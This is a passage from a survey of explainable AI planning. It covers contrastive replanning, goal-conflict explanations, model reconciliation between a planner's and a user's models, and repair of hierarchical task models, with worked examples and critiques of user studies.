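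Bercher and colleagues concluded that explanations are an important and beneficial feature, but that designers should think carefully before showing them to users who haven't asked. The comments support the claim of a benefit, but the ratings don't. The working prototype lets users ask "why?" at any step, but the trial didn't test this because the researchers wanted everyone in the second group to get the same explanations at the same points.

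## Answering why the plan does this and not that

A proof can show that the house needs wiring, but a builder probably knows that already. A builder who asks "why the fast method?" more likely expected the slow one and wants to know what was wrong with it. Answering a contrastive question like this ("why this rather than that?") means explaining something about the alternative as well as the plan.

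### The alternative behind "why?"

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) retells a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When asked why he robbed banks, he answered that that was where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the person asking may have wanted to know why he robbed anyone at all.

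Researchers call the alternative in such a question a foil. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out that users often leave some or all of the foil unstated. In "Why doesn't the plan use the slow method?", the foil is every plan that uses that method, and in "Why this plan?", it is every other plan. The answer should let the user check that the alternatives wouldn't work or would be no better.

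In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) made answering such questions a goal for planning research. They listed six that a planner should be able to answer: why it did something, why it didn't do something else, why its choice is better, why something can't be done and, during execution, why it needs to replan and why it doesn't. They argued that people who ask the first question often mean the second. In a short plan, the user can already see what an action is for, so "why did you do A?" tends to mean "I would have done B".

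In their example, two rovers must send back data from a rock, data from a soil sample and a picture. The plan takes 53 time units, and Rover 0 samples the rock. If a user asks why, the planner could answer that Rover 0 needs the sample in order to send the data, which is true but obvious. Fox and colleagues treated the question as "why not Rover 1?" and worked through several follow-ups:

1. They removed the action in which Rover 0 samples the rock and ran the planner again. Rover 1 now did everything, and the plan took 63 units.
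2. A user might then ask why Rover 1 does everything. They required Rover 0 to do something, and the planner added a pointless drive to the rock.
3. They required Rover 0 to achieve a goal without sampling the rock. The planner found no plan.

The user now knows that Rover 0 is useful only for the rock, but not why. Fox and colleagues found the reason by reading the problem description. Rover 0 can't reach the soil, and only Rover 1 carries a camera that can take the picture.

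### From a question to a second plan

Krarup and colleagues turned this idea into a general procedure:

1. The user fills in a contrastive question about the plan on a form.
2. The program turns the question into a constraint.
3. It compiles the constraint into the planning model, which means rewriting the model so that only plans obeying the constraint will solve it.
4. The original planner solves the rewritten model.
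5. The program checks the new plan against the original model and shows the two plans side by side, with the differences in colour.

The user can then add another constraint by asking about the new plan, or go back to an earlier plan. Krarup and colleagues call this "model restriction" because each question narrows the set of acceptable plans.

This can help when a plan looks wasteful. In *Model-Based Contrastive Explanations for Explainable Planning*, Krarup, Cashmore and colleagues describe a robot that has to visit several waypoints. Its plan takes 19.80 time units and includes going from waypoint 2 to waypoint 1 and straight back. If the user asks why it goes straight back, the program forbids that move, and the best route then takes longer, at 20.81 time units.

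To find out which questions to support, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people animations of three plans. A family crossed a river in a boat, trucks and planes delivered packages, and a robot arranged objects on a grid. The participants, none of whom worked in planning, wrote down 168 questions. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, and 151 fitted one of seven types:

| Question | Times asked |
|---|---|
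| Why is A in the plan, rather than left out? | 75 |
| Why does the plan use A at this point, rather than B? | 35 |
| Why is A not in the plan? | 17 |
| Why does A come before B, rather than after it (or the reverse)? | 10 |
| Why does A happen outside a certain period, rather than only within it? | 6 |
| Why does A happen at this time, rather than some time earlier or later? | 6 |
| Why does A not happen within a certain period? | 2 |
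| Anything else | 17 |

These figures are good evidence that people ask "why" about plans, but weaker evidence that they have an alternative in mind. If someone asked only why an action was in the plan, the researchers counted the question as asking why it was included "rather than left out", a contrast they supplied themselves. The clearest evidence that people had an alternative in mind comes from the 35 questions that compared two actions. One participant, for example, asked why the son had swapped places with the fisherman when the fisherman should have picked up the daughter.

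### Three moves or four

In the Sussman anomaly, block C starts on A, and the goal is a pile with A on B and B on C. The problem is small enough to follow one complete compilation. Suppose a user asks, "Why does the plan not move C from A onto B?"

The constraint is that the plan must include this move. Krarup and colleagues add it to the model with a new kind of fact, has_done, which records that a particular action has run. Let *Ps* be the model's kinds of fact, *As* its action definitions and *G* its goals. If the question is about action *o* with arguments *χ*, the new model has:

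- *Ps*′ = *Ps* ∪ {has_done}
- *As*′ = (*As* \ {*o*}) ∪ {*o*′}
- eff⁺(*o*′) = eff⁺(*o*) ∪ {has_done}
- *G*′ = *G* ∪ {has_done(*χ*)}

Here *o* is the action of moving a block, and *χ* is (C, A, B), for moving C from A onto B. The replacement action *o*′ works like *o*, but also makes has_done true for whichever move it carries out. At the start, has_done(C, A, B) is false. Making it true is now one of the goals, and only the move in the question can do that, so every solution must include that move. The planner needs no changes, because this is an ordinary planning problem with one extra goal.

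| Move | Original plan | Plan that must move C onto B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C from A to the table | C from A onto B |
| 2 | B onto C | C from B to the table |
| 3 | A onto B | B onto C |
| 4 | – | A onto B |

Any plan that includes the required move needs at least four moves. C has to end up on the table, so it must move twice, and A and B must each move once.

*Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) gives a format for comparing two plans that lists the actions kept, removed and added, and the difference in cost. Here two actions are kept, one is removed and two are added, so the answer to the user is that moving C onto B would make the plan one move longer.

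This is a good reason to put C on the table, but the planner never recorded it. Nonlin-DR's recorded reason for the same choice was "first in the list". The comparison also reveals waste that a proof of necessity would not.

The answer depends on the exact wording of the question. If the user asks why C goes from A to the table, the program forbids only that move, and the result is the same four-move plan. If it forbade every move of C to the table, there would be no plan, because C has to be at the bottom of the pile.

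### Actions that are there only because the user asked

Krarup and colleagues use the example of a warehouse with six shelves in a ring and two robots, Tom and Jerry. Only one robot fits beside each shelf. A robot must set up a shelf before either robot can put a pallet on it, and can't set up a shelf while carrying a pallet. The original plan delivers two pallets in 20 minutes.

| The user asks why | New plan | Explanation |
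|---|---|---|
| Tom moves from shelf 1 to shelf 2 | 23.5 minutes | Tom would block shelf 1, where Jerry has to deliver a pallet |
| Tom sets up shelf 6, instead of loading the pallet there | None | Both robots would be holding pallets, with no shelf ready |
| Tom sets up shelf 1 so early, rather than at least eight minutes later | 27.5 minutes | Jerry would have to wait for Tom to finish and move away |

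The program produces only the new plans. Krarup and colleagues worked out the explanations in the last column by reading them.

Requiring the planner to include an action can lead to an unhelpful answer, because the planner may include the action without using its result. If a user asks why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4, the planner sends Tom to set it up, and then nobody puts anything on it. The resulting plan takes 23 minutes but doesn't show whether shelf 4 could have been useful.

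Krarup and colleagues tried to fix this with a stronger constraint that requires a chain of effects from the user's action to a goal. The planner then had Tom put a pallet on shelf 4, pick it up again and carry on, which took 29 minutes. Setting up the shelf now contributed to a delivery, but the detour was still pointless. Ruling out every such detour would probably take a much longer search.

Fox and colleagues had noticed a similar problem with inserting a user's action partway through a plan. The planner might immediately undo the action and return to its original plan. Forbidding it to revisit the earlier state wouldn't be enough, because it could rejoin the original plan a few steps later. They suggested that the explanation could then compare the costs of the two routes.

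### How long an answer takes

Users won't ask many questions of a program that takes an hour to answer each one. Krarup and colleagues tested the speed of their compilations on 12 competition problems about scheduling a space station's crew, stacking crates and running lifts. They generated ten random questions of each type for each problem, 840 in all, and gave the planner three minutes per question for most of them.

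The planner answered 754 questions. For each problem, the median answer took less than four seconds longer than finding the original plan, but individual answers ranged from 117 seconds slower to 245 seconds faster. A constraint can speed up planning by cutting off unpromising parts of the search.

The 86 failures are more serious than they may look because they include a quarter of the questions about why an action was in the plan, the type people had asked most often in the first study. In the two smallest crew problems, the planner failed on all 20 of these questions. Krarup and colleagues suspect that the forbidden actions were essential, in which case the right answer would be that no plan can do without them. But the planner couldn't prove that, so a user would learn only that it had found no plan in three minutes.

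Some of the random questions also led to better plans. In one crate-stacking problem, the constraint shortened the plan from 256 time units to 171. A user who asks "why not B?" may therefore find that B was the better choice. But a worse second plan doesn't prove that B is the worse choice, because the planner may have missed a good way to use B, just as it missed the better plan the first time.

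To test the effect of follow-up questions, Krarup and colleagues added up to 12 constraints, one after another, to each of 30 problems. With a five-minute limit, the planner could still solve 20 of the problems with all 12 constraints. When planning became much slower, the cause was usually one particular constraint rather than the number of constraints.

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) applies the same procedure to hybrid systems, in which some quantities, such as the water level in a tank, change continuously while the plan runs.

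### What users thought of the comparisons

In their second study, Krarup and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to imagine working in the warehouse and to question the plan until they were satisfied. Everyone could ask contrastive questions and see the new plans. Ten of them also saw the differences and costs highlighted.

| | Highlighted comparison | Plans side by side only |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 5.1 | 3.7 |
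| Average time | 24.2 minutes | 21.1 minutes |
| Median satisfaction, out of 5 | 4 | 3 |

The study therefore tested only the highlighting. Both groups had replanning, so the results can't show whether it is better than a causal explanation or no explanation. The statistics also look too strong. With ten people in each group, the reported *t* value of 5.57 would give a *p*-value of about 0.00003, but the paper reports 0.0000001. This suggests that the test treated each questionnaire answer as if it came from a different person.

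People rated whether they felt they understood the plan, but their understanding was not tested. Their comments are more informative. Several liked seeing how a change affected the plan, but they also wanted the logic behind each decision, and one expected "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else".

A list of differences doesn't contain that argument. In 2024, Krarup and three colleagues published a method meant to find it. According to their later study of human explanations, the method removes details from both versions of the problem until the difference in quality is as small as possible. In the warehouse, for instance, ignoring the rule that only one robot fits beside a shelf would remove the delay caused by keeping Tom at shelf 1, which would identify the blocked shelf as the reason.

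### Asking about a method instead of an action

These procedures forbid or require actions. In a hierarchical plan, the user may want to ask about a method, since one choice of method can add dozens of actions. The same approach should work for methods. The program would forbid or require a method for one task, run the planner again and compare the results.

The compilation could be simple. Suppose the task is *t* and its methods are *M*(*t*). The program gives the task a new name, *t*\*, in the one place the user asked about, and then restricts the methods for that name:

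- To forbid method *m*: *M*(*t*\*) = *M*(*t*) \ {*m*}
- To require method *m*: *M*(*t*\*) = {*m*}

The new name prevents the constraint from affecting the same task elsewhere, such as the wiring in a second house.

To answer the builder's question, the program would require the slow method and find that the total, including overhead, was £300 higher. Nonlin's goal structure and decision graph left out that comparison. Replanning after the late kitchen delivery would also show that the reason no longer applied, because the slow method would then be cheaper.

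As of late 2026, no published hierarchical planner appears to answer questions in this way, so there is no test of whether it helps people. Winikoff's explanations for goal-based agents come closest. The relevant alternatives are found from the tree of goals. An alternative counts only if it and the agent's action could have been the first steps of different options at the same choice. If the user doesn't name an alternative, the explanation covers all of them. But the program never plans the alternative, so it can report that the agent preferred its own staff card, but not what would have happened if the agent had borrowed one.

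Anyone who implements the hierarchical version will have to deal with the knowledge in the methods. Fox and colleagues cite a maxim that a planning model should contain "axioms, not advice", meaning what is possible in the world rather than how to go about the task. Methods are largely advice. If a builder asks why the plan doesn't use heaters to dry the plaster, and no method includes heaters, the planner will find no plan that uses them. The builder could easily take this to mean that heaters wouldn't work, when it only reflects what the methods' author wrote down.

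The comparison could also become hard to read, because replacing the method for a task near the top of the hierarchy might change most of the actions below it. It would probably be more useful to compare the plans at the level of that task and show the actions only if the user asks for them.

### What a second plan can't settle

Fox and colleagues aimed to explain why the planner made its decisions, which they distinguished from making sense of a plan. But replanning doesn't examine those decisions, and Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations can't directly address questions about the planning process. This limitation matters a great deal to a modeler who is about to reorder the list that Nonlin-DR chose from, though not to someone who only wants to know whether three moves are better than four.

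Replanning also cannot show whether an alternative is worse in the world or only in the model. If the rovers' map is out of date and Rover 0 can now reach the soil, the planner would still find no plan in which Rover 0 collects the soil sample, and checking this result against the original model would not reveal the mistake.

Asking more questions wouldn't help either. Constraints only rule out plans that the model allows, so they can't bring back a plan that the model wrongly excludes. A user who knows about the new route could keep adding constraints and never see it used. Krarup and colleagues accept that some users will end up rejecting every plan they are offered. The program cannot determine whether such a user has found an error in the model or misunderstands the task.

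### Goals that exclude one another

A second plan is also only one example. If the builder requires the slow wiring and gets a plan that finishes late, some other plan with slow wiring might still finish on time. Eifler and colleagues (2020) instead worked out which desired properties cannot occur together in any plan. When a user asks why the plan lacks one property, the answer is another property that the plan would have to give up to gain it.

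In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) define two kinds of set for answering why a plan does one thing and not another. Let *G* be the set of everything the user would like.

- A conflict is a set of goals in *G* that no plan can achieve together, although removing any one of them makes the rest achievable.
- A correction is a set of goals that the user could drop from *G* to make the rest achievable, with no unnecessary goals in it.

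In their example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match are both in the evening, so {dinner, match} is a conflict. The two corrections are {dinner} and {match}. Shopping is in neither, because the parent can shop and still do either of the others.

Now suppose the current plan includes shopping and the match, and the parent asks why it doesn't include dinner. The program collects

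{*K* \ *A* : *K* is a conflict and *K* ⊆ *T* ∪ *A*}

where *A* is the set of goals in the question and *T* is the set that the plan already achieves. It keeps only the smallest results. With *A* = {dinner} and *T* = {shopping, match}, the only conflict that qualifies is {dinner, match}. Taking away dinner leaves {match}, so the answer is that cooking dinner would mean missing the match.

The answer holds for every plan the model allows, so it is stronger than a comparison with one alternative. Goals can also cover what happens during the plan, such as never taking the children to the shop. If the builder's deadline and the slow wiring conflicted, the builder would know that no plan could include the slow wiring and still meet the deadline.

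The parent still has to decide which goal to give up, since only the parent knows how much each is worth. The system's planner, Fast Downward, has no methods. In a hierarchical version, a conflict would mean only that the methods provide no way to achieve both goals.

The number of conflicts can also grow exponentially with the number of goals. Fouilhé and colleagues tested their system on a task with 19 goals, which had 224 conflicts and 313 corrections. They calculated these in advance because doing it during the conversation would have been too slow.

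### Questions in ordinary language

A program can easily handle a form with seven types of question, but people have to learn to use it. *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (2024) let transport dispatchers type questions in their own words. The program matched each question to a template, filled in the gaps and turned the result into a logical formula that it could check against the planner's search, so it could answer only questions that fitted a template.

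Fouilhé and colleagues use a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to translate in both directions. They took their types of question from interviews with people at a manufacturing company who were going to use such a planner. If the parent asks, "How can I find time to cook dinner?", the system works as follows:

1. The language model classifies the question as a "how" question about the goal "cook dinner".
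2. An ordinary program looks up the corrections and finds that the parent must give up the match.
3. The language model turns this into a sentence and can answer follow-up questions about it.

A correctly translated question gets a result that follows from the planning model, because the language model doesn't calculate the conflicts. Before answering, the system shows the user its interpretation of the question so the user can spot a bad translation.

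The system also suggests questions. In a pilot study, people without planning experience often struggled to think of questions and asked only a narrow range. In the main study, the suggestions accounted for 62% of the questions asked.

In that study, 131 participants had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon in the 19-goal task. Each goal was worth points, and the best possible total was 27. One group talked to the language model, while the other chose from fixed questions and received answers from templates.

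| | Fixed questions (65 people) | Language model (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| People who reached 27 | 9 | 10 |
| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The language model made no significant difference to the scores, but people who used it rated the explanations as more helpful for improving their plans and making the task easier. They asked half as many questions, but those questions led to about 42 checks on average, because a single question such as "can I add any other goals?" could trigger a separate check for each goal.

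In the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33). Fouilhé and colleagues take this to suggest that the system helps those who engage with it. It could equally mean that people who put more effort into the task both asked more and planned better. Every participant had some form of explanation, so the study doesn't measure whether explanations are better than none. Fouilhé and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people did better when shown goal conflicts than when given no explanation.

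The researchers checked 100 of the questions by hand and found that the language model had translated 91 correctly. Many of the mistakes were harmless requests for clarification. In others, the model treated a new question as a follow-up and replied without consulting the conflicts. Those mistakes are harder for a user to notice, because the reply may sound as confident as one based on a calculation. A newer model would probably make fewer of them.

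Fouilhé and colleagues did not check whether the final answers were correct. With 224 conflicts to draw on, the language model often has to select and summarise them. It could leave out the one conflict the user would have been happy to resolve, and the user would have no reason to ask about it.

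## Explaining a plan to someone with a different model of the task

Someone who rejects every plan offered may have a different model of the task, and recorded reasons don't help much with that. A goal structure entry linking the plastering to the flooring explains their order only to someone who already accepts that flooring needs finished plaster. A proof or a second plan has the same weakness, because the planner derives both from its own domain model.

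Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, called explanations based only on the planner's own model a "soliloquy". They proposed comparing that model with the user's and telling the user just enough to make the plan look right to them too. Krarup and colleagues instead add the user's constraints to the planner's model and do not try to change the user's beliefs.

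### Why decorating takes six days

Suppose that in DECORATE the plastering takes three days, every other action takes one, and the services from outside, such as the plumbing, are ready. The best plan takes six days:

- Days 1 to 3: plastering, with the basement floor and the painting done alongside it
- Day 4: flooring
- Day 5: carpentry
- Day 6: sanding and varnishing the floors

The owner of the house doesn't know that flooring needs finished plaster, or that sanding the floors needs finished painting. In Tate's method, both are supervised conditions with matching orderings, and the owner doesn't know about the orderings either. The owner therefore expects the flooring on day 2, as soon as the basement floor is down, then carpentry on day 3 and varnishing on day 4. The owner also expects the plasterers to finish on day 3 without delaying anyone, so the whole job should take four days.

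| What someone tells the owner | Shortest plan the owner can now see |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 days |
| Sanding needs finished painting | 4 days |
| Flooring needs finished plaster | 6 days |
| Both | 6 days |

The fact about painting changes nothing by itself, because the painters can finish on day 1. The fact about plaster alone makes six days the best possible time.

Chakraborti and colleagues define this kind of explanation using two models, *M*ᴿ for the planner (R stands for robot) and *M*ᴴ for the human. Each contains the starting state, the goals, and the actions with their conditions, effects and costs. *C*(*π*, *M*) is the cost of plan *π* in model *M*, and *C*\*(*M*) is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. A plan that doesn't work in a model has infinite cost there.

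The planner starts with a plan *π*\* that is optimal in its own model, so *C*(*π*\*, *M*ᴿ) = *C*\*(*M*ᴿ). An explanation is a set of corrections that turns *M*ᴴ into a new model *M̂*. It is complete if

*C*(*π*\*, *M̂*) = *C*\*(*M̂*)

This means the user can no longer see a better plan. For the owner, the two sides are 6 and 4 before the explanation about the plaster, and 6 and 6 after it. Chakraborti and colleagues also allow weaker explanations that only reduce the difference between the two sides. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a later book, keeps the stricter requirement that the plan become optimal for the user.

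In the house example, a plan's cost is the time from start to finish. The 2017 definitions by Chakraborti and colleagues instead add up the costs of the actions, which would give eight days for any order of the work.

### Searching through possible models

To find the corrections, the program writes each model as a set of short statements, Γ(*M*), such as "flooring has the precondition plastering finished". It can then count the differences between two models. A minimally complete explanation is a complete one that minimises

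|Γ(*M̂*) Δ Γ(*M*ᴴ)|

where Δ picks out the statements that appear in one set but not the other. The program looks for it as follows:

1. Start with the user's model.
2. Make one correction, either adding a statement from the planner's model or removing one that the planner's model doesn't contain.
3. Find the cheapest plan in the corrected model. If it is no cheaper than *π*\*, stop.
4. Otherwise, try other corrections and combinations, smallest first.

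In the owner's case, the search ends after one correction. To save time, the program first tries corrections to actions that appear in either the planner's plan or the plan the user would expect.

A minimally complete explanation can stop working when the user learns something else. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Its "tuck" action does both. The user knows none of this and can't see why the robot tucks in its arm before carrying a block to another place.

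The minimally complete explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. If the user later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, the plan looks wrong again, because the user thinks lowering the torso takes a separate action. A different explanation, which avoids this problem, is that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it. The plan then still looks optimal if the user later learns that the arm must be tucked.

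The longer explanation is monotonic, meaning the plan stays optimal for the user whichever of the remaining differences they discover. To find the shortest monotonic explanation, the program starts from the planner's model and works backwards. It looks for the largest set of statements that it can leave uncorrected, in any combination, without making *π*\* look worse than some other plan, and tells the user the rest. In the house example, it can leave out the fact about painting but not the one about plaster, so the minimally complete explanation is also monotonic.

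| Explanation | What the user hears | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Model patch | Every difference | The plan is optimal and stays so |
| Plan patch | Differences in the actions the plan uses | The plan works, but may not look optimal |
| Minimally complete | The fewest corrections that make the plan optimal | The plan is optimal until the user learns more |
| Minimally monotonic | The fewest corrections that keep it optimal | The plan is optimal and stays so |

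Chakraborti and colleagues tested the searches on four standard planning problems from each of three domains. They made the user's model by randomly removing conditions and effects from the planner's model.

| Domain | Differences | Minimally complete | Search time | Minimally monotonic | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 10 | 2–3 corrections | 12–127 seconds | 3–5 corrections | 305–1,101 seconds |
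| Rover | 10 | 1–2 | 13–105 seconds | 1–2 | 2,018–3,801 seconds |
| Logistics | 5 | 4–5 | 71–100 seconds | 4–5 | 9–14 seconds |

In BlocksWorld and Rover, the user needed to hear at most half of the differences, and often far fewer. In Logistics almost every difference mattered, so there was little to leave out. (This is also why the monotonic search was quick there. Nearly every statement it tried to leave out spoiled the plan, so it soon had nothing left to try.)

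The search is slow because each step involves solving a planning problem. In another test, one BlocksWorld problem took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten. Chakraborti and colleagues also tried a shortcut that replaces the search for an optimal plan with simpler checks, such as whether every action in the plan supplies something. It usually gave an explanation of the same length. But for two Logistics problems, it gave three corrections when a complete explanation needed five, so the user could still have seen a better plan.

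### Explaining a route through rubble

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on people in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation: An Empirical Study*. In their scenario, a robot inside a damaged building plans a route, while its commander outside has a map from before the disaster. The disaster has blocked some paths with rubble and opened others.

In one experiment, 22 people played the robot's role. They saw the true map and the plan, and marked corrections on the commander's map to show that the plan was the best one. Each person explained 12 plans. The 12 people who had no instruction about length mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other 10 had to use as little information as they could, and most of their explanations were minimally complete.

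This is fairly good evidence that people will explain a plan by correcting someone else's map. But they were given a map and asked for corrections, so the result doesn't show that they would have chosen this kind of explanation themselves. They were also more sure that corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added written notes. Some compared the plan with a particular alternative or worked out the cost of each.

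In the other experiment, 27 people played the commander in a game. For each of 12 maps, they decided whether the robot's route was the best or merely one that worked. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. People who asked for explanations chose correctly in the large majority of cases. Most also found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

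The scoring makes these results look stronger than they are. Whenever players received a complete explanation, the right answer was "optimal", so a player who believed everything the robot said would have done well. The plan patches were a better test, because on some maps they showed that the route worked but not that it was optimal, and players usually noticed. But because every plan in the game was workable and every correction was true, the experiment can't show whether explanations help people recognize a bad plan. If the robot had been wrong, more trust would have been a poor outcome.

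A robot can also avoid the need for an explanation by choosing a route that the commander already expects. The maps gave some idea of what this costs:

| Robot's choice | Average corrections to explain | Average cost of the route |
|---|---|---|
| Best route | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Route the commander expects | 0 | 16 |

Players asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was optimal on their own map, possibly because they found it hard to tell that the route was the best one. The figure comes from only 40 cases, and the paper's counts are hard to follow. It reports 447 cases in all, but 27 people with 12 maps each would make 324.

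### Users who know the task in less detail

The owner who expects a four-day job is missing particular facts. Other users have a simpler picture of the whole task. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) designed explanations for these users in *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*.

*Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) describes a user's level of expertise by the kinds of fact that the user leaves out. If Λ is the set of missing facts, the user sees each state *s* as *s* \ Λ. In the simplest version, the same facts also disappear from the conditions and effects of every action. Any plan that works in the full model still works in the simplified one, but the simplified model also allows plans that would fail in reality. This is why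 the user sees options that the planner has ruled out.

Their main example is a rover on Mars that can collect a rock sample only if its battery is more than 75% full. It returns to its lander to recharge before going to the rock. A user who doesn't think about batteries asks why it doesn't go straight there. The program doesn't know how much this user knows, but it can use the question to find out:

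1. It lists the possible simplified models, from the full one to one that leaves out every fact the user might not know.
2. It keeps those in which the user's suggested plan would work.
3. It takes the simplest of these and looks for missing facts that rule out the suggestion.
4. It tells the user the set of facts that requires the fewest changes to their model.

The program doesn't have to identify the user's exact model. A fact that rules out the suggestion in the simplest models also rules it out in any more detailed model where it would otherwise work. In the example, the program only needs to explain the 75% requirement, even if the user doesn't know about the other battery levels or how many samples the rover can hold.

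Users can suggest several alternatives at once, and finding the smallest explanation is then NP-complete. Sreedharan and colleagues also wrote a faster, greedy version that repeatedly picks the fact with the lowest cost for each alternative it rules out. They tested both on 30 problems from each of five domains, leaving out half of the kinds of fact. These are the average results for four alternatives, with the cost measured as the number of changes to the user's model:

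| Domain | Cost of telling everything | Smallest explanation | Greedy explanation | Time for smallest | Time for greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | 91 | 17.2 | 18.5 | 25 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Rover | 193 | 10.9 | 11.4 | 204 seconds | 49 seconds |
| Satellite | 63 | 43.3 | 43.9 | 19 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Woodworking | 154 | 28.6 | 30.4 | 25 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Sokoban | 221 | 136.4 | 141.9 | 9 seconds | 5 seconds |

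The greedy explanations were only slightly longer. The domain has a far larger effect on how much the user has to be told. A Rover user hears about a twentieth of what is missing, while a Satellite user hears more than two-thirds. That is 43 changes, which is a lot for anyone to take in.

Sreedharan and colleagues also demonstrated the idea on a robot putting away groceries. The robot asks a person to put the sugar on a high shelf. If the person asks why the robot can't do this itself, it answers that it can't reach. If an expert suggests gripping the jar lower down, it answers that its arm would hit the table. Both answers are true, and each responds to what the person suggested.

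*Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) applies the same approach when no plan exists. The user believes the task is possible, so the program adds missing facts to the user's model until the task is impossible in that model too.

These levels of detail form a different kind of hierarchy from the one a hierarchical planner uses. A simpler model in Sreedharan and colleagues' hierarchy has the same actions but fewer facts, so some of the actions' conditions and effects are missing. Going up a level in a task hierarchy replaces the actions with a larger task. If the owner's model leaves out the fact "plastering finished", the owner still sees all six actions in DECORATE but wrongly expects them to take four days. Someone who sees only "DECORATE, six days" knows less about the work but has no false belief about when the flooring can start.

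The two owners need different explanations. One needs to learn that flooring depends on plaster, and the other may want to see what DECORATE includes. In 2018, Sreedharan and colleagues left abstraction over tasks for future work.

### When the user's methods are different

Two people's models can differ in their methods as well as their conditions, and in some ways the consequences of differing methods are worse. If the owner's idea of decorating doesn't include painting, a plan that includes painting is invalid in the owner's model, not just expensive, because it can't come from decomposing the original task.

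Reconciling hierarchical models would require new kinds of statement, such as "DECORATE includes painting" or "DECORATE puts plastering before flooring". This would sometimes produce several minimal explanations of very different quality. Tate's method contains both an ordering and a condition that put the plastering before the flooring. If the owner knows neither, telling them either would raise their estimate from four days to six. Each counts as one correction, but only the condition gives a reason for the order.

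A user's model may also include a method that the planner doesn't have, such as drying the plaster with heaters. The planner could "correct" the user's model by removing the method, but, as with replanning, this wouldn't show that heaters don't work.

The closest formal work comes from research on helping people write domain models. In *Change the World*, Lin and Bercher (2021) consider a user who supplies a plan that is invalid under the model and who wants the model changed to make the plan valid. They found that deciding whether suitable changes exist is NP-complete in most versions of the problem, for both ordinary and hierarchical planning.

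Lin and Bercher (2023), in *Was Fixing This Really That Hard?*, looked more closely at hierarchical models. Someone provides a list of plans that should be solutions, and the program may add actions to methods, delete actions from them, or delete orderings. Lin and Bercher identify three things that make this hard:

- **Finding the decomposition.** The program has to work out which combination of methods could produce the plan. This is hard even if the only permitted change is deleting orderings. It might seem enough to delete all of them, but the program would still have to find methods that produce exactly the right actions.
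- **Matching the actions.** Even with the decomposition in hand, the same action may occur several times. If a rescue plan contains the same flight three times, the program has to decide which flight in the plan is which flight in the decomposition without breaking any orderings.
- **Placing a missing action.** Even with both of those settled, an action missing from the decomposition could belong to any of several methods. If the program doesn't need to add actions, the remaining problem is easy, in the sense that the time it takes grows only polynomially.

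Supplying a whole missing method doesn't make the problem easier. Lin and Bercher point out that adding a method amounts to adding an empty one and filling it with actions, so the program still has to choose which actions to add and where to put them.

Lin and Bercher also consider a list of plans that should *not* be solutions. This is closer to explaining a plan, because an explanation has to rule out plans like the owner's four-day schedule. For this version, the program may also need to add orderings, such as putting plastering before flooring. They proved that this version is NP-hard and lies in Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains NP and is probably larger.

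These results don't directly measure how hard it would be to explain a hierarchical plan. A planner explaining its own plan already has the correct methods and the decomposition it used, which could make the job easier. But Lin and Bercher require only that the plan be a solution, whereas model reconciliation also requires that the user see no better plan. Lin and Bercher also allow any change to the model that makes the plan a solution, whether or not the change is true.

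This matters for the practical tools that have followed. In 2026, Lutalo and Bercher, in *Automated Repair of Totally-Ordered Hierarchical Task Network Domains via Context-Free Grammars*, used a language model to add missing actions to methods whose subtasks form a fixed sequence. Such methods work like the rules of a grammar, with compound tasks as phrases, actions as words and the plan as a sentence. The program works in three stages:

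1. It removes methods that couldn't have contributed to the plan.
2. It replaces all the names with numbers and labels, and asks the language model which actions to insert, using as few as possible.
3. It uses a standard parsing algorithm to check that the corrected methods produce the plan.

The test set had 156 problems, made by randomly deleting actions from the methods of competition domains. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 145 of them and an open-weight model solved 140. An earlier technique, which turns the repair into another planning problem, solved 76 in its fast version and 57 in the version that guarantees the fewest insertions. o4-mini also found the smallest repair for 42 of those 57. It failed mostly on plans longer than about 40 actions. It is a 2025 model, and newer ones would probably fail less often.

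This is a large improvement as a tool for modellers, but its repairs could make poor explanations. Suppose the owner's methods for both DECORATE and INSTALL SERVICES lack painting. Adding it to either method might produce the right sequence of actions, and the parser would accept both repairs. With the names hidden, the language model cannot tell that painting belongs with decorating. A program that told the owner "painting is part of installing the services" would make the plan valid in the owner's model, but the reason would be false. Restricting the repairs to statements in the planner's own model would prevent this.

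### Tasks that are impossible for reasons of quantity

Some disagreements concern amounts and rates rather than conditions or methods. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, a thesis by Sarwar, also applies model reconciliation to hybrid systems. It covers tasks that the user thinks are possible but the planner can't carry out.

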